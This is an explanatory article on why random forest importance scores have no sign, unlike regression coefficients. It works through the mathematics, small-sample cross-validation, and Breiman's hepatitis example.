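# Random Forest Feature Importance and Signed Regression Coefficients in Small-Sample Scientific Prediction

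## Random forests, regression coefficients and small samples

A random forest is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by combining many decision trees, each grown on a slightly different version of the same data. Leo Breiman set out the standard form of the method in *Random Forests* (2001), and researchers in medicine, ecology and many other fields now use it. The software also returns an importance score for each feature (an input variable, also called a predictor or covariate). Linear and logistic regression, which are older methods, produce an equation in which every feature has a coefficient, a number with a plus or minus sign.

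A researcher who fits a random forest to records on 100 patients might get a bar chart of feature importance with hours of exercise at the top. The chart would not show whether patients who exercise more do better or worse, which is probably what the researcher most wanted to know.

Algamdi and Alghamdi (2026), in *Prediction of factors contributing to Pain Intensity among low back pain patients*, fitted a random forest to data on 61 hospital patients to separate "strong" from "very strong" pain. Exercise time ranked fourth, with a score of 3.17, but the score did not show whether more exercise went with more or less pain. To find the direction, they used a different model and a different kind of summary. In the test set, the forest identified none of the patients with the less severe pain, so the ranking illustrates how importance scores are reported but is poor evidence about back pain.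 *Machine learning v. traditional regression models predicting treatment outcomes for binge-eating disorder* includes regression coefficients in a supplement because its importance scores also lack direction.

### Trees and forests

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as "is the patient over 60?". Each answer sends the case down one of two branches, until it reaches an end point called a leaf. The tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf, or the most common class if the outcome is a category.

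The algorithm chooses a question by trying many pairs of a feature and a threshold and keeping the pair that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. Impurity measures how mixed a group is. It is the variance for a numerical outcome and usually the Gini index for an outcome with two classes. The Gini index is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases in one class. It is 0 if all the cases are in the same class and 0.5 if the classes are equal in size.

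Suppose that 50 of 100 patients recovered, so the impurity is 0.5. A split on age produces one group of 60 patients, 40 of whom recovered, and another of 40, 10 of whom recovered. The two groups have impurities of 0.444 and 0.375. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.417, so the split reduces impurity by 0.083. The algorithm makes the split with the largest reduction, then repeats the search inside each group.

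A single deep tree follows the accidents of its data closely. A forest averages many trees to smooth these out:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample: from *n* cases, pick *n* at random with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Grow a tree on that sample. At each split, pick a few features at random and search only among them.
3. Keep splitting until the groups are very small.
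4. Repeat with new random draws, then average the trees' predictions, or take the class that most trees predict.

In *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, Biau and Scornet (2015) give the default settings of the R package randomForest. It grows 500 trees and, for a numerical outcome, considers a third of the features (rounded up) at each split and does not split groups with fewer than five cases. For classification, the usual advice is to try the square root of the number of features at each split and to let groups shrink to a single case. With 100 features, a forest would consider 34 at each split for a numerical outcome and 10 for classification.

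Step 2 makes the trees differ, though it often excludes the best feature. Averaging cancels errors only if the trees make different ones, and Breiman proved that, when the trees are right on average, a forest's mean squared error is at most the average tree's error multiplied by the correlation between the trees' errors. *When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) describes earlier findings that the randomness also restrains the model when the data are noisy. Combining trees can reduce error substantially even with modest data. On a sonar data set with 208 cases and 60 features, the average single tree in Breiman's forest misclassified 31.7% of cases and the whole forest 15.9%.

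Each bootstrap sample omits about a third of the cases. With 100 cases, the chance that a given case is never drawn in 100 draws is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. The omitted cases are "out of bag" for the tree trained on that sample. To estimate the forest's error, the software predicts each case using only the trees that did not train on it.

### Two importance scores

The software can compute importance in two ways, and published charts do not always make clear which one they show.

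Impurity importance comes from the training process itself. Every split reduces impurity by some amount, as in the example above. The software multiplies each reduction by the share of cases that reach the split, adds up the results for all the splits on a given feature, and averages the totals over the trees:

$$\text{importance of feature } j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{trees}}\;\sum_{\text{splits on } j} (\text{share of cases}) \times (\text{fall in impurity})$$

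where *M* is the number of trees. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) gives its other names: mean decrease in impurity or, with the Gini index, Gini importance or mean decrease Gini. Packages scale the total differently, so a score is only comparable with other scores from the same forest.

Permutation importance measures how much a finished forest's prediction error rises when the software shuffles one feature's values among the out-of-bag cases and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, the importance of age is the rise in error after shuffling ages among patients. This score is also called mean decrease in accuracy.

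Breiman tried the procedure on 435 members of the US Congress, using their votes on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error rate. A forest that used this issue alone misclassified 4.3% of members, about the same as a forest that used all 16. The importance score shows that this issue divided the parties, but not which party voted yes.

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a guide to the widely used Python package, describes the test for any fitted model and any table of data, so the test requires neither out-of-bag cases nor a forest. The user computes the model's score on the intact data, shuffles one column several times, and subtracts the average score after shuffling from the original. The guide warns that the result describes a particular model, so a feature that matters little to a bad model could matter a great deal to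 a good one.

Permutation importance can be negative. In the back-pain study, body weight scored −3.80, which means that the forest predicted slightly better with the weights shuffled, not that heavier patients had less pain. A negative score can occur by chance when a feature contributes little.

### Regression coefficients

A linear regression predicts a numerical outcome from a weighted sum of the features:

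$$\text{predicted } y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_px_p$$

The weights *b*₁ to *b*ₚ are the coefficients. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, explains a coefficient as the influence of a one-unit change in a feature on the outcome when the other features are held fixed. Suppose a regression predicts a symptom score from weekly hours of exercise, age and sex, and the coefficient for exercise is −1.5. This means that, among patients of the same age and sex, each extra hour of exercise a week goes with a symptom score 1.5 points lower, on average. If the researcher adds or removes a feature, the comparison changes, and the coefficient may change too.

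The size of a coefficient depends on the units of measurement. Measuring exercise in minutes instead of hours changes the coefficient from −1.5 to −0.025, so a large coefficient does not prove that a feature is important. Standardising removes the units by multiplying the raw coefficient by the standard deviation of the feature and dividing by that of the outcome. If exercise has a standard deviation of 2 hours and symptoms one of 12 points, the standardised coefficient is −0.25, so patients who exercise one standard deviation more score a quarter of a standard deviation lower on symptoms. Neither changing the units nor standardising alters the sign. Grömping is sceptical of using standardised coefficients to rank features, because they depend on each feature's spread, which has no bearing on how strongly the feature acts.

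A different group of 100 patients would have given a different coefficient, and the standard error estimates how much the coefficient typically varies from one such sample to another. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the model's assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of samples. With a standard error of 0.6, the interval for exercise runs from about −2.7 to −0.3, entirely below zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so with 25 patients instead of 100, the standard error would be about 1.2 and the interval would run from roughly −3.9 to 0.9. The estimate would still be negative, but the data would be compatible with either a positive or a negative true coefficient.

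Logistic regression handles outcomes with two classes, such as recovered or not. It uses the same weighted sum to predict the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. Logarithms of odds are hard to interpret, so researchers usually convert each coefficient *b* to an odds ratio, *e*ᵇ, which is above 1 when the coefficient is positive and below 1 when it is negative.

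*Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, an analysis of data on 387 women, reports both a Gini importance and an odds ratio for a woman's attitude to contraception. Her attitude score had a Gini importance of 30.01, the highest of any feature, and an odds ratio of 1.532, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.43. Unlike the Gini importance, the odds ratio can be read as a change in odds for each extra point on the score. Among women alike on the other features, each extra point goes with about 53% higher odds of having used contraception. The probability rises by less than 53%, and the size of the rise depends on the starting probability. An extra point corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 61%, or from 20% to about 28%.

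### Cross-validation and the cost of few cases

A model will look more accurate than it is if it is tested on the cases used to fit it, so researchers usually use cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the cases into five parts, fits the model on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. The average of the five results estimates how well the model would predict new cases. Because the division is random, many researchers repeat the whole procedure with new divisions. *Repeated Internal Validation and Interpretation of Models Predicting Surgery*, a study of knee injuries, ran five-fold cross-validation ten times and computed permutation importance in each of the 50 test parts.

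Cross-validation gives a fair estimate of a model's accuracy, but the estimate is imprecise when there are few cases. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on separate data, using brain-imaging studies and simulations. With about 100 cases, the estimate was off by more than ten percentage points roughly one time in ten. Much of this error is unavoidable. If a model that is right 75% of the time is tested on 100 independent cases, chance alone produces a margin of about seven points either way. The margin is about 14 points for 25 cases and under four for 400. The median sample size in the 642 brain-imaging studies that Varoquaux counted was 89.

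Researchers can easily underestimate these errors if they judge them by how much results vary between folds, because the folds share most of their training data. In Varoquaux's simulations, this method gave margins of error at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. Trying several analyses and reporting only the best one adds to the error. Varoquaux altered the labels in one brain-imaging data set so that no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%, then ran nearly 50 standard variants of the analysis. Scores ranged from 44% to 52% on the full data, but on a third of the data one variant scored 71% by chance.

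In their back-pain study, Algamdi and Alghamdi held back 30% of their 61 patients for testing, fewer than 20 people. Their forest's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, was 0.607, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.340 to 0.875. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the interval ranges from worse than guessing to good.

Coefficients and importance scores both vary from sample to sample. Standard regression output includes a standard error for every coefficient, but Grömping notes that users of random forests do not usually compute the equivalent for importance scores. When an ordinary regression has more features than cases, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, so the researcher has to drop features or add constraints.

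### Predicting, describing and intervening

Whether a missing sign matters depends on the researcher's goal. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, divide data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction (estimating what would happen if the world were different). They treat a simple association between two variables as an elementary form of prediction. When choosing between forests and regressions, it helps to separate association from prediction, because a forecast can be accurate even if nobody knows the direction of each feature's association with the outcome.

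- **Predicting** is estimating the outcome for new cases. A hospital that wants to know which patients are at high risk can use a forest without any signs, provided that it predicts well.
- **Describing an association** is finding out how the outcome varies with a feature in some population, perhaps among people alike in other respects. Direction is part of the answer.
- **Estimating the effect of an intervention** is working out what would happen if somebody changed the feature. This needs a direction too, but the direction of an association may be the wrong one.

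Hernán and colleagues give an example from heart failure, where a previous hospital stay may help to predict death. A positive sign on that feature would correctly describe the association, but refusing to admit patients in order to lower their risk would be disastrous.

Adjusting for more features does not always help. Smoking in pregnancy affects birthweight, which in turn affects an infant's risk of death. Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked have lower mortality than those whose mothers did not. An analyst who adjusts for birthweight, a strong predictor, can therefore wrongly conclude that smoking protects these babies. Hernán and colleagues argue that avoiding this mistake requires knowledge of what causes what, and that no measure of accuracy computed from the data can replace that knowledge. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same point and adds that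 a sound estimate of a causal effect may be of little use for predicting individual cases. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2011) had already found that researchers in many disciplines mistakenly assume that a model that explains well must also predict well.

There are three main views on what researchers should do when they have few cases and a feature importance chart that doesn't show the direction of effects. The first is that they should learn from whichever model predicts best, often a forest, because a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to nature. The second is that they should fit a model simple enough to read and take the direction from its coefficients. The third is that they should keep the forest and compute direction from it afterwards, for instance by plotting how its average prediction changes as one feature varies. The choice depends largely on whether forests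 predict better when data are few, whether their importance rankings are stable, how often a coefficient has the wrong sign, and whether forests and regressions pick out the same features given the same data.

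## Why importance scores have no sign

Impurity importance and permutation importance both measure how much a feature helps a forest predict the outcome. A feature that lowers the outcome gets the same score as one that raises it if both help equally.

Importance scores cannot show the direction of an association, because they stay the same when every association is reversed. A researcher can check this on any data set by reversing the sign of the outcome, so that a symptom score of 12 becomes −12, and fitting the forest again with the same random draws. A linear regression would reverse the sign of every coefficient, but the importance scores do not change. Each possible split separates the cases as well as it did before, so the trees have the same splits, and each prediction error keeps its size but changes sign. The scores also stay the same if the researcher predicts "not recovered" instead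 of "recovered".

### How impurity importance loses the sign

A split sends *n*_L cases with feature values below the threshold to the left and *n*_R cases to the right. Their mean outcomes are *m*_L and *m*_R. The difference *m*_R − *m*_L is positive if the outcome tends to rise with the feature and negative if it tends to fall.

The variance of all *n* cases has two parts: the variance inside the groups and the variance between the group means. Splitting removes the second part. The overall mean lies closer to the larger group, at a distance of *n*_R/*n* times the difference from the left mean and *n*_L/*n* times the difference from the right mean. Squaring these distances and weighting them by group size gives the reduction:

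$$\frac{n_L}{n}\left(\frac{n_R}{n}(m_R-m_L)\right)^2+\frac{n_R}{n}\left(\frac{n_L}{n}(m_R-m_L)\right)^2=\frac{n_L n_R}{n^2}\,(m_R-m_L)^2$$

The difference between the groups enters only as a square, which discards the information about which side was higher.

For example, suppose the four cases on the left of a split have outcomes of 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the four on the right have 5, 5, 7 and 7. The means are 2 and 6, so the reduction in variance is (4 × 4 / 64) × 4² = 4. The variance is 5 before the split and 1 inside each group after it, which also gives a reduction of 4. If the two groups swap sides, the means are 6 and 2 and the difference is −4, but the reduction is still 4.

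The same formula, doubled, works for two classes, because the Gini index is twice the variance of an outcome coded as 0 or 1. In the earlier split on age, 40 of 60 patients recovered in one group and 10 of 40 in the other, so the formula gives 2 × (60 × 40 / 100²) × (0.667 − 0.25)², or 0.083, as before. The example did not specify which group was older, and the result is the same either way.

A feature's importance is a weighted sum of these reductions. None of them is negative, so a split adds to the total whether the outcome rises or falls as the feature increases.

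In *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, Scornet (2020) calculated the total variance reduction for a simple case, where the outcome is a linear function of independent features plus noise and each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, a tree cuts a feature at the middle of its range. If the coefficient is *β*, the first cut reduces the variance by *β*²/16. The cuts in the two halves together remove another *β*²/64, the next four *β*²/256, and so on. The sum approaches *β*²/12, which is the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature, so coefficients of +3 and −3 both give an importance of 0.75.

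The sign also does not affect the shape of the trees. In this setting, the best feature to split on is the one with the largest product of *β*² and the squared width of its remaining range.

Scornet also points out that the limiting score stays the same under any strictly increasing or decreasing transformation of a feature. For example, replacing patients' ages with their years of birth reverses the sign of the regression coefficient but leaves the importance unchanged.

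These results apply to trees of limited depth. In trees that keep splitting until each leaf holds one case, noise also adds to the importance scores, which is one reason to doubt rankings from small samples.

### Impurity importance as an R-squared

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025) prove in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* that a feature's impurity importance in a single tree, divided by the variance of the outcome, is the R-squared of a linear regression. R-squared is the share of the outcome's variance that a regression accounts for.

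The regression does not use the original features. Its inputs are new variables, one for each split in the tree:

- Cases that go left at the split get the value √(*n*_R/*n*_L).
- Cases that go right get −√(*n*_L/*n*_R).
- Cases that never reach the split get 0.

If the two groups are equal in size, the values are +1, −1 and 0. An ordinary regression of the outcome on all of these variables reproduces the tree's predictions exactly, a result that Agarwal and colleagues take from Klusowski and Tian. To find the importance of age, they keep only the variables from splits on age and compute the R-squared of that smaller regression. The variables from different splits are uncorrelated in the training data, so the features' R-squared values add up to the R-squared of the whole tree.

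In the example with eight cases, there is one split and one new variable, *s*, which is +1 for the four cases on the left and −1 for the four on the right. The regression is:

$$\text{predicted } y = 4 - 2s$$

The tree predicts 2 to the left of the split and 6 to the right. The split accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance, so R-squared is 0.8. Swapping the two groups changes the regression to 4 + 2*s* but leaves R-squared at 0.8.

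The tree therefore contains a coefficient with a sign, here −2 or +2. The sign disappears when the software reports the equivalent of an R-squared. The same happens in an ordinary regression with one feature, where an R-squared of 0.8 can come from a line that slopes up or down. If a tree splits on a feature several times, it has several of these coefficients, and their signs may differ.

### How permutation importance loses the sign

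Permutation importance is the difference between two prediction errors, so it is less obvious that it involves squaring an effect. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived its value for a model that has learned the true relationship exactly. Suppose that the true relationship is linear, that the feature *x* has coefficient *β*, and that each outcome also includes some random noise *ε*, which averages zero whatever the values of the features. The derivation has four steps:

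1. With the data intact, each prediction misses by *ε* alone, so the expected squared error is the variance of the noise.
2. Shuffling replaces a case's value *x* with the value *x*′ from another case. The prediction changes by *β*(*x*′ − *x*).
3. The prediction now misses by *ε* − *β*(*x*′ − *x*). The square of this is *ε*² − 2*εβ*(*x*′ − *x*) + *β*²(*x*′ − *x*)². The middle term averages zero, because the noise is unrelated to the features.
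4. The two values *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so their squared difference is, on average, twice the variance of the feature.

The rise in error is what remains:

$$\text{permutation importance} = 2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

If the variance is 1, coefficients of +3 and −3 both give a score of 18. Suppose *x* is −1 for half the cases and +1 for the other half. After shuffling, half the cases happen to receive the same value as before, so their predictions don't change. The other half receive the opposite value, so their predictions move up or down by 6. The squared change is 36 for these cases and 0 for the rest, which averages to 18.

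The relationship does not have to be linear. In an additive model, each feature has its own curve *f*(*x*), and the prediction is the sum of the curves. Step 2 then changes the prediction by *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*), and the result is:

$$\text{permutation importance} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)$$

The variance of a curve, Var(*f*(*x*)), measures how much it moves up and down, and turning the curve upside down doesn't change it. Scornet proved that when the features are also independent, impurity importance approaches this variance, which is half the value that permutation importance approaches. The two scores then rank the features in the same order, and neither has a sign. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a coefficient of either 3 or −3, the permutation importance is 1.5 and the impurity importance is 0.75.

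Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive the same formula for linear models and prefer to report its square root. This puts the score on the same scale as a coefficient but does not restore the sign, because the square root of *β*² is the absolute value of *β*. For coefficients of +3 and −3, the score of 18 becomes 4.24 in both cases.

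These formulas give the value that the score estimates, which will differ from the number the software prints because a forest grown on 100 cases will not have learned the true relationship exactly. Ramosaj and Pauly (2019), in *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*, proved that a forest's score is correct on average in very large samples if the features are independent and the forest's predictions converge on the truth. Bladen and colleagues found in simulations that their formulas are also reasonable approximations for forests. The argument about reversing the outcome needs none of these assumptions, so it holds even for a forest that predicts poorly.

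### What a negative score means

A negative permutation score, like the one for body weight in the back-pain study, does not indicate a negative effect.

A formula in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) helps to explain why, because it covers linear models whose coefficients may be wrong. The paper measures importance as the ratio of the two errors. Rewritten as a difference, and for a feature that is independent of the others, the formula is:

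$$\text{permutation importance} = 2\,b\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

Here *b* is the coefficient in the fitted model. The covariance, Cov(*x*, *y*), is positive if the feature and the outcome rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises. If *b* has the correct sign, it matches the sign of the covariance, and their product is positive. The score is negative only if *b* has the wrong sign. The table shows four cases in which the feature has a variance of 1.

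| True coefficient | Coefficient in the fitted model | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | 18 |
| −3 | −3 | 18 |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.08 |

A strong negative effect has a large positive score if the model captures it. The two negative scores are identical although the true effects are opposite, so readers cannot tell from a negative score which direction the model got wrong. Negative scores are also likely to be small, because a model will rarely get the direction of a strong effect wrong.

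A tree in a forest may likewise split on a useless feature because the outcomes on the two sides of the threshold happen to differ among its training cases. Since this difference is due to chance, some samples of out-of-bag cases will show the opposite pattern. In those samples, shuffling the feature moves some cases away from a misleading prediction, and the error falls.

Ramosaj and Pauly proved that the expected score of an uninformative feature is exactly zero for any number of cases or trees, provided the features are independent and the software's sampling and shuffling meet some restrictions. Individual scores will therefore fall on both sides of zero. Ishwaran (2007), in *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests*, takes both zero and negative scores to mean that a feature is not predictive. He analysed a simplified score in which a case takes random turns down the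 tree once it reaches a split on the feature. In the limit where the tree's predictions are correct, this score is always zero or positive, so negative values reflect errors in the fitted tree.

Some researchers use the negative scores to estimate how large a score can be by chance. *Clinical End-Points Associated with Mycobacterium tuberculosis and Lung Cancer* treats a feature as informative only if its score is greater than the absolute value of the most negative score. In the back-pain study, body weight scored −3.80, so this rule would exclude every feature that scored less than 3.80, probably including exercise time, which scored 3.17. *Comparison of parametric and machine methods for variable selection*, a study of simulated genetic data, uses the same threshold but warns that it may let through too many features in genome-wide data.

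### Features with no single direction

Each feature discussed so far has a direction that its importance score doesn't show. Other features have no single direction, so attaching one sign to their scores would be misleading.

The simplest case is a U-shaped relationship. Discomfort, for instance, is high in a room that is very cold or very hot and low in between. Consider four cases:

| *x* | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
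|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The outcome is the square of *x*, so *x* determines it completely. But a linear regression gives *x* a coefficient of 0 and predicts 2.5 for every case, because the outcome's fall over negative values of *x* cancels its rise over positive values.

A tree can fit these data with two splits. The first, at −1.5, separates the case at −2 from the other three. The mean outcome falls from 4 to 2 as *x* crosses this threshold, and the variance falls by 0.75. The second split, at 1.5, divides the remaining three cases. Here the mean rises from 1 to 4, and the split contributes 1.5 after weighting by the share of cases. The mean moves in opposite directions at the two splits, but their contributions add up to 2.25, the entire variance of the outcome. If the model has learned the true curve and *x*′ is a random draw from the same four values, the permutation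 importance is twice that, or 4.5.

A regression can also fit the curve if the researcher adds *x*² as a feature. The coefficients are then 0 for *x* and 1 for *x*². The direction of the relationship depends on both terms together. Here, the outcome falls as *x* increases toward zero and rises as *x* increases beyond it.

The sign of a straight line's slope can depend on which cases are in the sample. Adding a fifth case to the table, with *x* = 3 and *y* = 9, changes the slope from 0 to about 0.9, although the relationship between *x* and *y* is the same. If the fifth case had *x* = −3 and *y* = 9 instead, the slope would be about −0.9. In a small sample, one or two people at one end of the range can determine whether a U-shaped association appears positive or negative.

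The direction of a feature's effect can also depend on another feature. Suppose that *y* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ and that each feature is −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability. The outcome rises with *x*₁ when *x*₂ is +1 and falls with *x*₁ when *x*₂ is −1. These effects cancel on average, so a linear regression on *x*₁ and *x*₂ gives both features a true coefficient of 0. Now suppose that a forest predicts *y* exactly. Shuffling *x*₁ changes its value in half of the cases, and in those cases the prediction switches between −1 and +1, which gives a squared error of 4. The average over all cases is the permutation importance of *x*₁, which is 2. The same reasoning gives 2 for *x*₂.

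The additive formula would wrongly predict a score of 0 here, because each feature on its own has a flat curve with no variance. An additive model has no interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature never depends on another.

Impurity importance becomes ambiguous in this case. A first split on either feature doesn't reduce the variance, because the mean outcome is 0 on both sides, and the second split removes all of it. A tree that splits on *x*₁ first therefore gives all the importance to *x*₂, and vice versa. Scornet proved a related result for a product of features distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Two ideal trees can make the same predictions but assign different importance to the same feature, with more going to whichever feature they split on second. He concludes that impurity importance is not well defined when features interact, and that getting a consistent value requires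 averaging over many trees.

A medical treatment could behave like *x*₁. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* gives a formula for the importance of a treatment that patients either receive or do not, under the usual assumptions for estimating its effect from data. The score depends on the square of the average effect and on how much the effect varies between patients, so a treatment can be important even if its average effect is zero. Suppose that half of all patients receive a treatment at random, and that it raises the outcome by 2 points for half of the population and lowers it by 2 for the other half. The average effect is zero, but the permutation importance is 2, as in the example with *x*₁ and *x*₂. A doctor would need to know which patients benefit, and neither the importance score nor the sign of the average effect would show this.

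### Direction in the forest's predictions

The forest's predictions preserve direction. In the example with eight cases, they show whether the tree gives 2 for low values of the feature and 6 for high values, or the reverse. The tree for the U-shaped data predicts 4, 1, 1 and 4. A tree that has learned the product predicts a rise with *x*₁ in one group and a fall in the other. The software discards direction when it condenses these predictions into one number for each feature. Direction can still be recovered from the forest. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2026), for example, uses which way cases go at each split.

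Any ranking by strength has to ignore signs. If three features have coefficients of −3, 0 and +2 on the same scale, the one with −3 should come first and the one with 0 last, and sorting by the signed values would not do this. Researchers who rank the features in a regression therefore drop the signs too:

- **Absolute coefficients.** *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses the size of the coefficients as the measure of importance in a linear model whose features share the same scale.
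- **Absolute *t* statistics.** A *t* statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error. In the earlier example, the coefficient for exercise was −1.5 and its standard error 0.6, so *t* is −2.5 and the importance is 2.5. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) calls this a natural choice for linear models, though less useful when a feature appears in several terms, as *x* does in a regression that includes *x*².
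- **The rise in error after refitting.** Bladen and colleagues also study a score that shuffles a feature in the training data, fits the model again and measures how much worse it predicts. In their linear model, this score is proportional to the size of the *t* statistic.

Mean absolute SHAP values have the same limitation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, and each feature's share can be positive or negative. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by its deviation from its mean. If the coefficient for exercise is −1.5, a patient who exercises two hours more than average has a SHAP value of −3 for exercise, and one who exercises two hours less has +3. These values average zero, so software usually takes their absolute values before averaging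 and reports an importance of 3. It would also report 3 if the coefficient were +1.5.

A bar chart of importance scores doesn't show whether each predictor raises or lowers the prediction, even if the scores come from a regression. A researcher can find the signs in the regression's coefficient table, but has to compute something else for a random forest.

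## The case for learning from an accurate forest

In his essay *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) argued for learning from the most accurate model. The essay appeared in the same year as his paper on random forests. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the first assume that the data came from a particular kind of equation, such as a linear or logistic regression with random noise, and estimate its coefficients. Members of the second treat the process behind the data as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and himself in the second.

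### Accuracy as a test of a model

Breiman compared nature to a box that turns features into outcomes. A model is another such box. The signs of its coefficients describe the model, and they describe nature only if the model behaves as nature does. The most direct test is to compare the model's predictions for new cases with what happened. Breiman concluded that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about how the data arose, and that conclusions from a model that predicts badly are questionable.

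One of Breiman's examples is a study of whether a university paid women less than men. The analysts regressed salary on gender and about two dozen measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted it as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear equation fitted the data. The usual checks might not have revealed a poor fit. When Breiman simulated data with seven features, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely non-linear.

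Several models may also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features from 30, and Breiman wrote that many of the resulting regressions usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each of these regressions implies a different set of important features. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same event. He suggested combining many models, as a forest does, as one remedy.

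Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, while a single tree got a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability. But he thought that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information". Probing a complex model can provide information, as can a simple equation. He advised finding the most accurate model first and then trying to understand why it works. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) disputes his premise that accurate models have to be complicated.

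### The hepatitis data

Breiman's main small-sample evidence comes from data on 155 patients with hepatitis, 32 of whom died. The data include 19 features, such as age, symptoms and blood tests. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong for 20.6% of patients, so a useful model needs a lower error rate.

Peter Gregory of Stanford's medical school had earlier reduced the 19 features to four: malaise, ascites (fluid in the abdomen), bilirubin and the physician's prognosis. Diaconis and Efron (1983), who count 33 deaths, describe how Gail Gong tested this choice. She drew 500 bootstrap samples of 155 patients and repeated the whole selection on each. Efron and Gong (1983) give the steps:

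1. Test each feature alone in a logistic regression, and keep those that are significant at the 5% level. In the original data, 13 passed.
2. Add these features to a single regression one at a time, until no further feature is significant at the 10% level. Five remained.
3. Repeat step 2 with those five at the 5% level. Four remained.

Across the 500 samples, the procedure selected prognosis (which Efron and Gong label histology) 59% of the time, bilirubin 48%, ascites 37% and malaise 35%. The last ten samples gave ten different lists, ranging from one to six features. Diaconis and Efron concluded that the original four features could not "be taken very seriously".

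Breiman fitted a logistic regression and a random forest to the same patient data. He held out a random 10% of the patients, measured each model's error on them, and averaged the results of 100 runs. With all 19 features, the regression's error was 17.4% and the forest's was 12.3%.

In the regression, features 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their standard errors, ignoring signs. In Diaconis and Efron's list, these are anorexia (loss of appetite) and spiders (spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin). For the forest, Breiman used permutation importance, which ranked features 12 (ascites) and 17 (albumin, a blood protein) far above the rest. He then tested small models that used only the top features.

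| Model | Features | Error | Patients out of 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | None | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression | Anorexia and spiders | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression | Ascites | 15.7% | 24 |
| Logistic regression | Albumin | 19.3% | 30 |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% | 19 |
| Random forest | Ascites | 14.3% | 22 |
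| Random forest | Albumin | 14.3% | 22 |
| Random forest | Ascites and albumin | No better than 14.3% | 22 or more |

The regression's two top features predicted worse than no features. In the forest, either ascites or albumin alone provided most of the accuracy. Breiman found that the two were highly correlated. He thought this explained Gong's results, because a model that already contained one gained little from adding the other, so neither could appear very often. One or the other was in seven of the ten lists that Diaconis and Efron printed. Efron replied that the figure for all 500 samples was 60%, hardly more than the 59% for prognosis alone.

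The table also contains evidence against Breiman's conclusion. Logistic regression did better with ascites alone than with all 19 features, and almost as well as the forest did with ascites alone. Ascites is a yes-or-no feature, so a model that uses only ascites can divide the patients into just two groups, and the forest's flexibility cannot explain its small advantage of about two patients. *Hepatitis Domain* (1988), the file that accompanies the data, lists five patients with no record for ascites, so a different treatment of missing values could account for the difference. The full regression may have done badly mainly because it had to estimate 19 coefficients from 32 deaths. Diaconis and Efron had already warned against using so many features with so few patients.

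A simpler analysis had identified the forest's two features 18 years earlier. In step 1 of Efron and Gong's procedure, albumin was the most significant feature and ascites the second. Each test was a logistic regression with a single feature, so each gave a signed coefficient.

### How Breiman looked for direction

To see the direction of each association, Breiman needed a second tool. He plotted ascites and albumin against the forest's estimated probability of death for each patient and smoothed the results into curves. He described the curves as almost linear and similar but did not say which way they sloped, so readers have to get the direction from the figure. For ascites, they also need to know whether "yes" or "no" was coded as the higher number.

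These curves do not hold the other features fixed. Because ascites and albumin are correlated, the curve for albumin partly reflects ascites. A regression with both features is meant to separate them, although collinearity makes this difficult. If the relationship is almost linear, a logistic regression on albumin alone would also have shown its direction, with a confidence interval.

### How much 32 deaths can show

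The difference between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients. Repeating the split 100 times reduces the effect of chance in how the data are divided, but it does not increase the number of patients. Breiman gave no margin of error for the difference, and calculating one would require knowing how many patients the two models classified differently.

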